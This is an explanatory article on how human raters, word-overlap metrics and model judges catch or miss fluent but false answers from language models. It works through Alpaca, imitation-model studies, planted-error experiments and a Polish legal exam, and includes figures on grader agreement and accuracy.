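# Fluent but wrong answers: how evaluations of language models catch or miss factual and arithmetic errors

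## How open-ended answers are graded

Researchers evaluate language models by asking them questions and grading the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because a program only has to compare the model's chosen letter with the correct one. Open-ended questions ask for free text, so the same correct answer can be one word, a full sentence, or three paragraphs with the word somewhere in the middle. A person or a program has to decide whether the text is right, and that decision can be wrong regardless of how good the model is.

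### Fluent wrong answers

A fluent wrong answer is a well-written, confident answer that contains a false statement or a miscalculation on a point that matters, so trivial slips don't count. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a similar test. It defines a "material error" as a false statement about what the question asks, such as the wrong year for the event in question, and its grading instructions exclude errors in details that nobody asked about.

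Two examples will come up repeatedly. The first is an answer from Alpaca, a Stanford language model, that gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam. Alpaca's developers published it in 2023 as an example of the model's mistakes. The capital is Dodoma, but Dar es Salaam is the former capital, is still the largest city, and has nearly all the foreign embassies, so the mistake is easy to make and easy to miss.

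The second example is a made-up journey. A traveller departs at 9:40, travels for 2 h 45 min, waits 35 min, and travels for another 1 h 50 min. The correct total is 5 h 10 min, with arrival at 14:50. The fluent wrong answer gives 4 h 50 min and 14:30. Because 9:40 plus 4 h 50 min is 14:30, a reader who checks only the last step will not find the error.

Bad writing is a different fault, and a reader can spot it without knowing the subject. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count both a misspelt greeting and an invented birthday as errors, but reserve the word "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods. They count an abstention ("I don't know") as a valid reply to a question about someone's birthday.

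Grading schemes differ in how they treat incomplete answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis sorts answers into four classes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it lacks the requested precision. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect, although it is the best presented of the three figures, with the requested decimal and the unit written out. Under the annotation guide of Feng and colleagues, an answer is incorrect if a required part is missing. A reply that names only a river's mouth when the question asks for source and mouth would therefore be incorrect under that guide but probably partially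 correct under the four-class scheme, so error rates from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

Some false answers would be true in a different context. Suppose a visitor to France asks for the emergency number and the model answers 911, which is the number in the United States. The Tanzania error is different, since no country has Dar es Salaam as its capital today. An error like the 911 answer can pass a careless check, because anyone who looks up "the emergency number is 911" without including the country will find plenty of pages that confirm it. Researchers sometimes put such mistakes into answers on purpose, as planted errors, to test whether a grader notices. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had a language model plant errors under the rule that each substitute must be of the same kind as the original, such as a gas for a gas or a country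 for a country. In one of the resulting answers, the American colonies throw off Spanish rule, as Mexico did.

### What each grader has to go on

**Human raters** judge an answer using information that depends largely on their instructions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, visitors type any question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer before the site reveals the models' names. Visitors can use their own knowledge or a search engine, but they don't have to check the answers. Feng and colleagues used a much stricter procedure. Two annotators worked independently from only the question and the answer, looked up the facts, recorded a source for every label and did not use language models. A third person settled their disagreements. The two annotators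 reportedly took 670 and 415 minutes to label 400 short answers, or between one and two minutes per answer. Both procedures are called human evaluation, but only the second reliably ensures that the rater sees the correct answer.

**Exact match and word overlap** need no judgement at all. Both compare the text with one or more reference answers, meaning answers that the makers of the test hold to be correct. Exact match accepts an answer only if its text equals a reference after some simple clean-up. The reading-comprehension test *SQuAD* (2016), for instance, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Its second measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

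F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are several references, the best score counts. A looser variant, containment, accepts any answer in which a reference appears somewhere.

Word-matching methods detect errors only through differences in wording, which don't always reflect differences in fact. If the reference is "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma", the wrong answer "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" gets an F1 of 0.67. Ignoring the article, the answer has seven words and the reference has five, and they share four. The correct one-word answer "Dodoma" gets only 0.33. If the reference is just "Dodoma", the correct answer scores higher and the wrong sentence gets zero, so F1 works far better with short references than with long ones. Checking whether the answer contains the reference can also miss errors, since "Dar es Salaam is the capital, not Dodoma" contains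 "Dodoma" and passes.

**A model judge** is a language model that researchers prompt to grade another model's answer. In single-answer grading, the judge receives the question and one answer and returns a score, often with an explanation. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* that such a judge can draw only on the knowledge stored in its parameters during training. Researchers may add a scoring guide or tell the judge to look for fabricated content. These additions change what the judge attends to but give it no facts about Tanzania. The question about the journey, however, contains every number the judge needs, so a judge that redoes the sum will find the error.

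In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. If one answer gives 14:30 and the other 14:50, at least one of them is wrong, and the judge can see where to check but not which is right. If both answers contain the same mistake, there is no conflict to notice. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. They also note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while scores given to answers individually are more likely to shift when someone replaces the judge.

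Either set-up can include a reference answer. The judge then has to compare two texts rather than know the fact, which is much easier. Unlike exact match, a judge can also recognise that "2:50 in the afternoon" and "14:50" are the same time. But someone has to supply the reference, and Doddapaneni and colleagues note that this may not be feasible for many open-ended questions. References can also be out of date or too narrow, so Feng and colleagues give their judge a short note of facts from Wikipedia alongside the reference list. The program that compiles the note receives the question but not the answer being graded, so a wrong answer cannot steer the search towards pages that seem to support it.

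**Claim-by-claim checks** split an answer into single statements and test each one against a source or a reference. Gharsallah and colleagues describe the version in RAGAS, a widely used software package. A language model breaks both the answer and the reference into small claims, and a second step checks whether the other text supports each claim. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers, and F1 combines them as before. Low precision indicates unsupported statements and low recall indicates omissions, so this method can distinguish a wrong answer from an incomplete one.

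Checking each claim separately gives a grader more chances to catch an error than giving one overall verdict. But splitting an answer into claims can remove context. If "In France, dial 911" becomes "the emergency number is 911", the claim may pass because it no longer mentions France. Most versions also count all claims equally. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Tanzania, and the answer says that Dar es Salaam is the capital, the largest city, a port, a financial centre and a place on the Indian Ocean. If a source supports the last four claims, the answer's precision, or share of supported claims, is 0.8 even though it gets the user's question wrong.

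### Measuring the grader

A grader can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). Some people who took the test for *Quasar* (2017), a set of trivia questions, were marked wrong for typing "0" because the reference answer was "zero". A reference list can also omit a valid answer, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does not treat a failed exact match as proof of a hallucination. Feng and colleagues call the two kinds of error lenient and strict. Their graders can give scores between 0 and 1, so lenient error is the average score that wrong answers receive, and strict error is the average amount by which correct answers fall short of 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, these are the false-pass rate among wrong answers and the false-fail rate among correct ones.

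Many studies instead report how often two graders agree, for instance a model judge and a human. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two graders who both accept most answers will agree often even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce. Say one grader accepts 75% of the answers and the other 70%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the answers and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would agree on 60%. Suppose that they in fact agree on 80%. Then

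kappa = (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5.

The graders achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

Kappa measures whether two graders agree, but graders who agree can both be wrong. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that where the truth is known, graders should be measured against it directly. Plain accuracy can mislead when most answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything scores 90% without catching a single error. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and the share of correct answers that it accepts. The grader that accepts everything gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which is the chance level. A grader that catches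 60% of the wrong answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones gets 0.75, even though its plain accuracy on the same 100 answers is lower, at 87%.

That second grader also shows why kappa can mislead. Its kappa against the truth is 0.50 if half of the answers are wrong, 0.41 if a tenth are, and 0.09 if one in a hundred is. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 in all three cases. (This holds only while the errors stay equally hard to spot. A test set full of subtler mistakes would lower both measures.)

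Collot and colleagues also argue that choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of any true difference between two models' error rates. If a grader catches a share c of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share r of correct ones, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by c − r, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the grader above, this factor is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If one model is wrong 40% of the time and another 20%, their measured error rates will be 30% and 20%, so the measured gap is half the real one.

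### Small language models

The size of a language model usually means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small language model is one that can run on a phone or a single consumer graphics card, which usually means up to about ten billion parameters. At four bits each, ten billion parameters take up five gigabytes.

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model, so claims about small models need to include the parameter count. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines them as models that fit on a common consumer device and respond fast enough for one user, which as of 2025 includes most models below ten billion parameters. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports upper bounds of roughly five to ten billion in published definitions. Some projects use limits well outside that range. *Less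 Is More* (2026), which deals with a mobile app, puts small models typically below three billion, while *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, goes up to about twenty billion because such models still run on a high-end laptop or workstation. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) calls models under three billion "tiny" instead.

Language models produce correct form more easily than correct content. *Less Is More* lists output in a perfectly valid format but with the wrong values among the typical failures of small models. A grader's false passes matter more when the model is wrong more often. The grader in the earlier example catches 60% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones. If a strong model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, the grader accepts 85 answers, of which 4 are wrong. If a small model gets 70 wrong, the same grader accepts 55 answers, of which 28 are wrong.

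## Alpaca and the imitation models of 2023: wrong facts that human raters let through

At the start of 2023, companies owned the language models that followed instructions well, and university researchers had no comparable model of their own to study. Meta then released LLaMA, a base model, for non-commercial use. Base models are trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. A base model may have learned the answer to a question and still reply with something else, such as a list of further questions.

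### Alpaca

*Alpaca* describes how Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford cheaply turned LLaMA into an assistant. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 175 instructions with human-written answers as examples, and had it write and answer new instructions. This produced 52,000 pairs for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these pairs, which means they continued its training on a set much smaller than its original training data. The first run took three hours on eight data-centre graphics cards and cost less than $100.

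The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. The questions came from the makers of Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca's recipe, and covered everyday uses such as email writing, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The margin of error for 179 comparisons is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest preference for either model. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity.

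The same announcement lists hallucination among Alpaca's faults. It seemed to be common, "even compared to text-davinci-003", the model that Alpaca had tied with. Taori and colleagues give the Tanzania error as an example and point out that Dar es Salaam was the capital until 1974, but they don't report how often Alpaca made such mistakes.

Alpaca could tie and still hallucinate because questions like the request for an email declining an invitation gave it few chances to get facts wrong. A vote for the better answer also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 evaluation by Zhang, Mai and colleagues at Stanford, including two of Alpaca's authors, makes this point about Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's rating there showed that visitors preferred it to weaker models, but not whether it hallucinated 1% of the time or 50%. *HELM Instruct* reused the Self-Instruct questions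 and had raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria instead, but factual accuracy was not a separate criterion.

### The Berkeley test

Other imitation models soon followed, including Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's, and many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023). Seven of the eight authors had built Koala, so they had good reason to hope the conclusion was right.

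"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Its main training set was a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, in amounts ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A second, narrow set contained about 6,000 short trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

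Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. For each prompt, they saw two unlabelled answers and chose the one with the better overall subjective quality or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. Gudibande and colleagues left out coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. About 70% of the imitation models' answers were rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings on the same task showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

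The factual scores looked very different. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Models that raters placed near ChatGPT scored a third to a half as high as it did on facts, and lower than their own base models. With more imitation data, the human ratings soon levelled off, while scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving stayed flat or fell. A larger base model raised both these test scores and GPT-4's ratings. On Natural Questions, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters added 3 points without imitation data and 5 points with the broad conversations. The larger model with imitation data still scored below the smaller one without it.

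Part of the fall may come from the grading. Natural Questions uses exact match, which can reject a correct name inside a chatty sentence, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the format of the tests. The same effect could have raised the scores of the trivia-trained models, which had been trained to give short answers. The drop from 17 to 10 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much knowledge was lost.

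 But the format can't explain the whole gap, since ChatGPT, whose style the models had copied, still scored 31.

What the models did pick up was style. Gudibande and colleagues compared LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's before and after imitation training. The last column compares ChatGPT with a second answer of its own, as a rough upper limit:

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
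|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model were asked how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training by trial and error. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer correctly described actor-critic methods as adding a critic, a network that estimates how good a situation is. The imitation model's answer described REINFORCE as having a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has none. A reader who doesn't know the subject has little reason to prefer either answer.

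Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or a lot of time can miss factual errors. Their evidence is indirect, because the ratings and the factual scores come from different questions, and they don't report how many of the 255 rated answers contained a false statement. Later experiments with planted errors directly measured how often raters passed wrong answers.

### Why style transfers more easily than facts

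Each fine-tuning step makes the next word of the teacher's answer a little more probable. Nearly every example has the same confident tone, and many share the same layout, so thousands of examples train the model toward the same style. In the table above, 20 million tokens were enough for the model to match ChatGPT's authoritative tone.

A given fact, such as the capital of Tanzania, may appear once in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples or not at all, and learning the capital of Kenya doesn't help with it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer with a direct sentence that names a city, but the model has to get the city from what it learned in pre-training. If the base model associates Tanzania most strongly with Dar es Salaam, the tuned model will wrongly name it as the capital. Gudibande and colleagues put the imitation data at roughly a thousandth of the pre-training data, too little to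 close the gap in knowledge between an imitation model and the model it copies.

Imitation can also encourage guessing. If the teacher model's answer contains facts the student model hasn't learned, the example trains the student to state something it has no basis for. Gudibande and colleagues, following an argument by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, suggest that developers may even want to avoid introducing new knowledge during fine-tuning.

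The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pre-training and that later tuning mostly selects a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports a version of it, finding that adapting a pre-trained model to a task often takes just kilobytes of information. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive further training, which a change of format alone wouldn't explain.

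### What the raters got right

The raters were also responding to a real improvement, since the imitation models stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions. The imitation models also produced less toxic text, because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. For someone who wants a polite email, a model that writes one is far more useful than a model that knows more but rambles. The crowd workers had to judge overall quality and had not been asked to check facts.

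I think this defence explains why people would prefer an imitation model to its base model, but it doesn't explain the near-parity with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT also followed instructions, and it had more knowledge than the imitation models. Either the prompts rarely required that extra knowledge or the raters didn't notice when the imitation models' answers lacked it. The published ratings don't show which explanation is right.

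### Later work on small models

Training small open models on the output of stronger ones, now usually called distillation, has become common, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had found that broad imitation did not improve problem solving. The most important qualification of that result came from mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on long worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% and the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At 32 billion, distillation reached 72.6%, against 47.0% for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from the same base model. The kind of output that a student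 model copies therefore matters a great deal.

Results on factual questions from the same family of models support the older finding. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared five distilled models with their base models on two factual question sets, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Average accuracy fell for all five, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost the most, dropping from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues graded answers with a model judge instead of exact match, so a chatty format is a less likely explanation here. However, some of the errors came from reasoning that kept repeating itself, and a model that fails to retrieve a fact hasn't necessarily lost it.

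Yao and colleagues also found that models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including R1, became more accurate on facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports the opposite for R1 on its three benchmarks, but likewise reports that the distilled models hallucinate more than ordinary versions of the same size.

Imitation can improve mathematics without improving facts because part of what looks like style in a mathematical solution is a useful way of working. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, collected 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems and separated them by whether the final answer was correct. Student models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones. A solution with a wrong result can still contain mostly sound steps, and it still shows how to break a problem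 down and keep going. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, also saw gains from artificial solutions altered to lead to wrong answers. Such training could help a small model add up the journey that starts at 9:40 without making it any more likely to name Dodoma.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested skills and knowledge separately. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and is corrected using the teacher model's word probabilities. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 809 questions about recent facts, using a teacher that answered 84.55% of them correctly. The student's accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. With a mathematics teacher, its score on new competition problems rose from 17.41% to 23.88%.

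The training objective was largely the cause. The usual objective weights each correction by the student's own probabilities, so a correct answer is reinforced very little if the student gives it a probability near zero. When Tang and Yang weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead, recall of made-up facts rose from 10.95% to 54.10% in one model and from 32.95% to 94.10% in another. Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers, as with Alpaca, is closer to this second objective. That fits the Berkeley result with trivia questions, where imitation could teach facts that the training data covered. Broad conversations cover very few of the facts that users might ask about.

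The effect of distillation on factual recall also depends on when in training it is applied. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students of one billion parameters. Moderate distillation from the start of training tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall. For a student already trained on four trillion tokens, distillation gave 57.8% accuracy on school mathematics problems, against 40.4% with ordinary training, but 53.9% on TriviaQA, against 56.7%. By that point the student had learned most of the facts on which the teacher was confident, and the teacher gave only weak guidance on the rest. Using the teacher only where it was confident preserved most of the factual recall, and the remaining gap closed after the final stages of training.

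Similarity scores, like human raters, can miss factual errors. In *PetQA* (2026), a test of veterinary knowledge, fine-tuning made all 14 models' answers to text questions more similar to the reference answers but lowered factuality for 11 of the models.

Very small student models may be the most prone to factual errors from distillation. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that distillation reduced omissions at every model size, but increased factual errors at 0.6 billion parameters with both teachers. Factual errors fell below their starting level only from 1.7 billion parameters with one teacher and from 4 billion with the other.

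## Planted factual errors ranked by people and by models

Gudibande and colleagues could only infer that crowd workers had overlooked false statements, because nobody had counted the false statements in the answers they rated. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (July 2023), planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong before anyone graded them. (Lippmann and Yang's later paper on altered solutions has almost the same title but is a different work.)

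### The experiment

Wu and Aji started with 80 test questions that Vicuna's developers had released. They dropped the questions on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation because the answers are laborious to check, and those that asked for creative writing or role play because judging the answers depends more on taste. That left 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. Tests with planted calculation errors came later.

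GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, covering six kinds of content at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Some answers were correct. Others had one minor factual error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The last two kinds had correct facts but contained either an advanced English learner's spelling mistakes or an intermediate learner's poor grammar. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and major errors were false facts and bad advice. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had left out the requested mistakes.

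Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders for each of 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. For each comparison, a grader picked the better answer or declared a tie.

The 377 crowd workers had good track records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They made about 14 comparisons each, which works out to one vote per comparison. The site made them wait 20 seconds before submitting, but most people need closer to 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons and spent about two minutes on each. "Expert" meant having at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so these judges were skilled readers of English but not specialists in the questions' subjects. The model judges were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1.

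### Elo ratings

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points after each comparison, depending on how surprising the result is. The expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Crowd workers' votes gave long correct answers a rating of 1091 and long answers with several major errors 1025. The expected score of the correct answer is therefore

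E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−66/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.684) = 0.59.

After a comparison, the rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. The correct answer gains 13 points if it wins, drops 19 if it loses, and drops 3 if it ties. Because the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation with 10,000 random orders.

An expected score of 0.59 for a correct answer against one with about three major errors is not much better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. For the same pair, the experts' ratings imply an expected score of 0.83, Claude-1's ratings imply 0.88, and GPT-4's imply 0.97.

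### What the graders preferred

These are the ratings for seven of the 12 kinds of answer:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
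| Correct with spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct with a learner's grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. With experts, halving the length lowered the score by 133 points and major errors lowered it by 270.

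GPT-4 reacted much more strongly to errors than the crowd did, but it also reacted strongly to other features, such as length and grammar. It rated long answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096). It also rated long answers with several major errors (861) above correct answers with a learner's grammar (771), while the experts rated the correct answers more than 200 points higher. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes identified the false statements but still preferred the longer answer.

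The graders also agreed little with one another. Cohen's kappa was 0.51 between the two model judges but only 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, and no pairing of a person with a model exceeded 0.14. Zheng and colleagues had reported about 80% agreement between models and people, but that figure falls to about 60% when ties and inconsistent votes are included.

People declared more ties than the models did, which pulls their ratings towards 1,000. A narrow spread can therefore mean that the raters didn't notice an error, or that they noticed it but thought it didn't matter. Other evidence suggests that inattention is common. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd annotations of longer texts, with an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the workers passed the check, while the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed it.

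Even careful annotators miss errors that nobody points out to them. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a language model flagged possible errors in summaries from an existing dataset, and people checked them. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled factually consistent.

### Weaknesses of the design

Some of the planted errors are debatable. In the published example about stress, the answer with minor errors recommends running a marathon, sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. Someone could reasonably prefer this answer to a blander one, and an invented meditation teacher is hardly a material error as Feng and colleagues use the term. The version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Readers can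 spot these errors without looking anything up, so the crowd's near-indifference to them is more worrying than its indifference to minor errors. But neither example resembles the Tanzania error, where the false statement is plausible and the question has one right answer.

The prompt asked the model judges to assess level of detail as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A judge that preferred a detailed answer with a small mistake to a short correct one was partly following instructions. The experiment shows how these judges weighed accuracy against detail under that prompt, and they might have weighed them differently under another.

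GPT-4 had written the answers it was judging. A general preference for its own text would have raised the ratings of all 12 kinds of answer together, but it could have counted against those in the learner's English, which is the least like GPT-4's normal writing. Wu and Aji therefore added Claude-1 as a judge, and it showed the same two preferences. Claude-1 rated long answers with several minor errors 130 points above short correct ones, compared with 110 for GPT-4. It rated answers with major errors 75 points above those with bad grammar, compared with 90 for GPT-4.

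Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for the crowd, so differences of a few dozen points between expert ratings mean little. Having fewer comparisons also keeps ratings closer to their starting value of 1,000, so the experts may have separated true from false somewhat better than their ratings suggest.

### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

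Wu and Aji's remedy was to ask three questions instead of one. Graders compared the two answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each quality got its own Elo rating. For GPT-4, they tried both a separate prompt for each quality and one prompt that covered all three. These are GPT-4's ratings for the 100-word answers and the short correct one:

| Answer | Overall | Accuracy, asked separately | Accuracy, asked with the other two |
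|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1200 | 1284 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1146 |
| One minor error | 1415 | 1120 | 1221 |
| Several minor errors | 1206 | 993 | 1054 |
| Several major errors | 861 | 794 | 805 |
| Correct with a learner's grammar | 771 | 1018 | 911 |

When a separate prompt asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 ranked short correct answers well above long ones with several minor errors, and correct answers in poor English above those with major errors. The improvement was smaller when one prompt asked about all three qualities. GPT-4 again ranked a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one, and it rated answers with three minor errors as more accurate than ungrammatical answers with no factual errors.

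This kind of spillover, where one quality of a piece of work colours the rating of another, is known as the halo effect. Separate prompts reduced it but didn't remove it. Even on accuracy alone, an answer with correct facts and a learner's grammar ranked about 100 points below a well-written answer with one minor error. The spillover also ran the other way, since GPT-4's language rating fell from 1415 for correct answers to 995 for those with major errors. (The language criterion included coherence and tone, so advice about Floga may have deserved some of that drop.)

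Rating accuracy separately barely helped crowd workers, who scored short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. Wu and Aji advise against relying on crowd workers. The experts still rated short correct answers (1040) no higher on accuracy than long answers with several minor errors (1044), though the "errors" in this comparison are the most debatable.

The difference between GPT-4 and the crowd makes sense, because a separate question helps graders who notice errors but let other qualities outweigh them, and it can't help graders who haven't checked the facts.

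Wu and Aji's paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025, with the same recommendation. Many evaluations already used lists of criteria by then, and later studies tested how much these lists help.

### Specialists and a model judge in a Polish legal exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) used subject specialists, whereas Wu and Aji's experts were good readers without subject knowledge. It tested three models on the written part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In this part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The official examining committee marked the models' drafts by its usual standards, with 50 points out of 100 needed to pass.

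Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same three drafts. They supplied it with criteria from the committee's documents, the maximum points for each and the correct legal analysis of the case. Each cell below gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second:

| Criterion | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30 points) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
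| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

All three drafts failed when the committee graded them and passed easily when GPT-4o did. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the two graders' scores were one point apart on language and 28 points apart on the use of the law. The committee found non-existent articles, real articles that didn't apply and, in GPT-4.1's draft, a legal problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o's feedback didn't mention most of these errors.

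The committee may have marked more strictly than GPT-4o, and it probably knew that it was reading machine-written work, since the models took the exam after the human candidates. Strictness would explain why the committee's marks were lower, but not why GPT-4o's marks failed to rank the drafts usefully. The committee's marks for the best and worst drafts differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's differed by only 5. The largest disagreement, 77 points, was over Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters whose draft the committee considered fit for disqualification. A team that relied on GPT-4o's marks would have concluded that Bielik was nearly as good at writing judgments as the two much larger models.

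The study covers only three drafts and one judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o. Still, GPT-4o had separate criteria and a correct analysis, both of which might have been expected to help. But it received all the criteria in one prompt, which had worked less well for Wu and Aji. Comparing a city's name with a reference is also much easier than deciding whether several pages of argument agree with a reference.

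Specialists graded better in this study mainly because they read closely. The drafts looked valid to the committee too at first, and it found the faults only on a second, careful reading.

### Later tests of separate criteria

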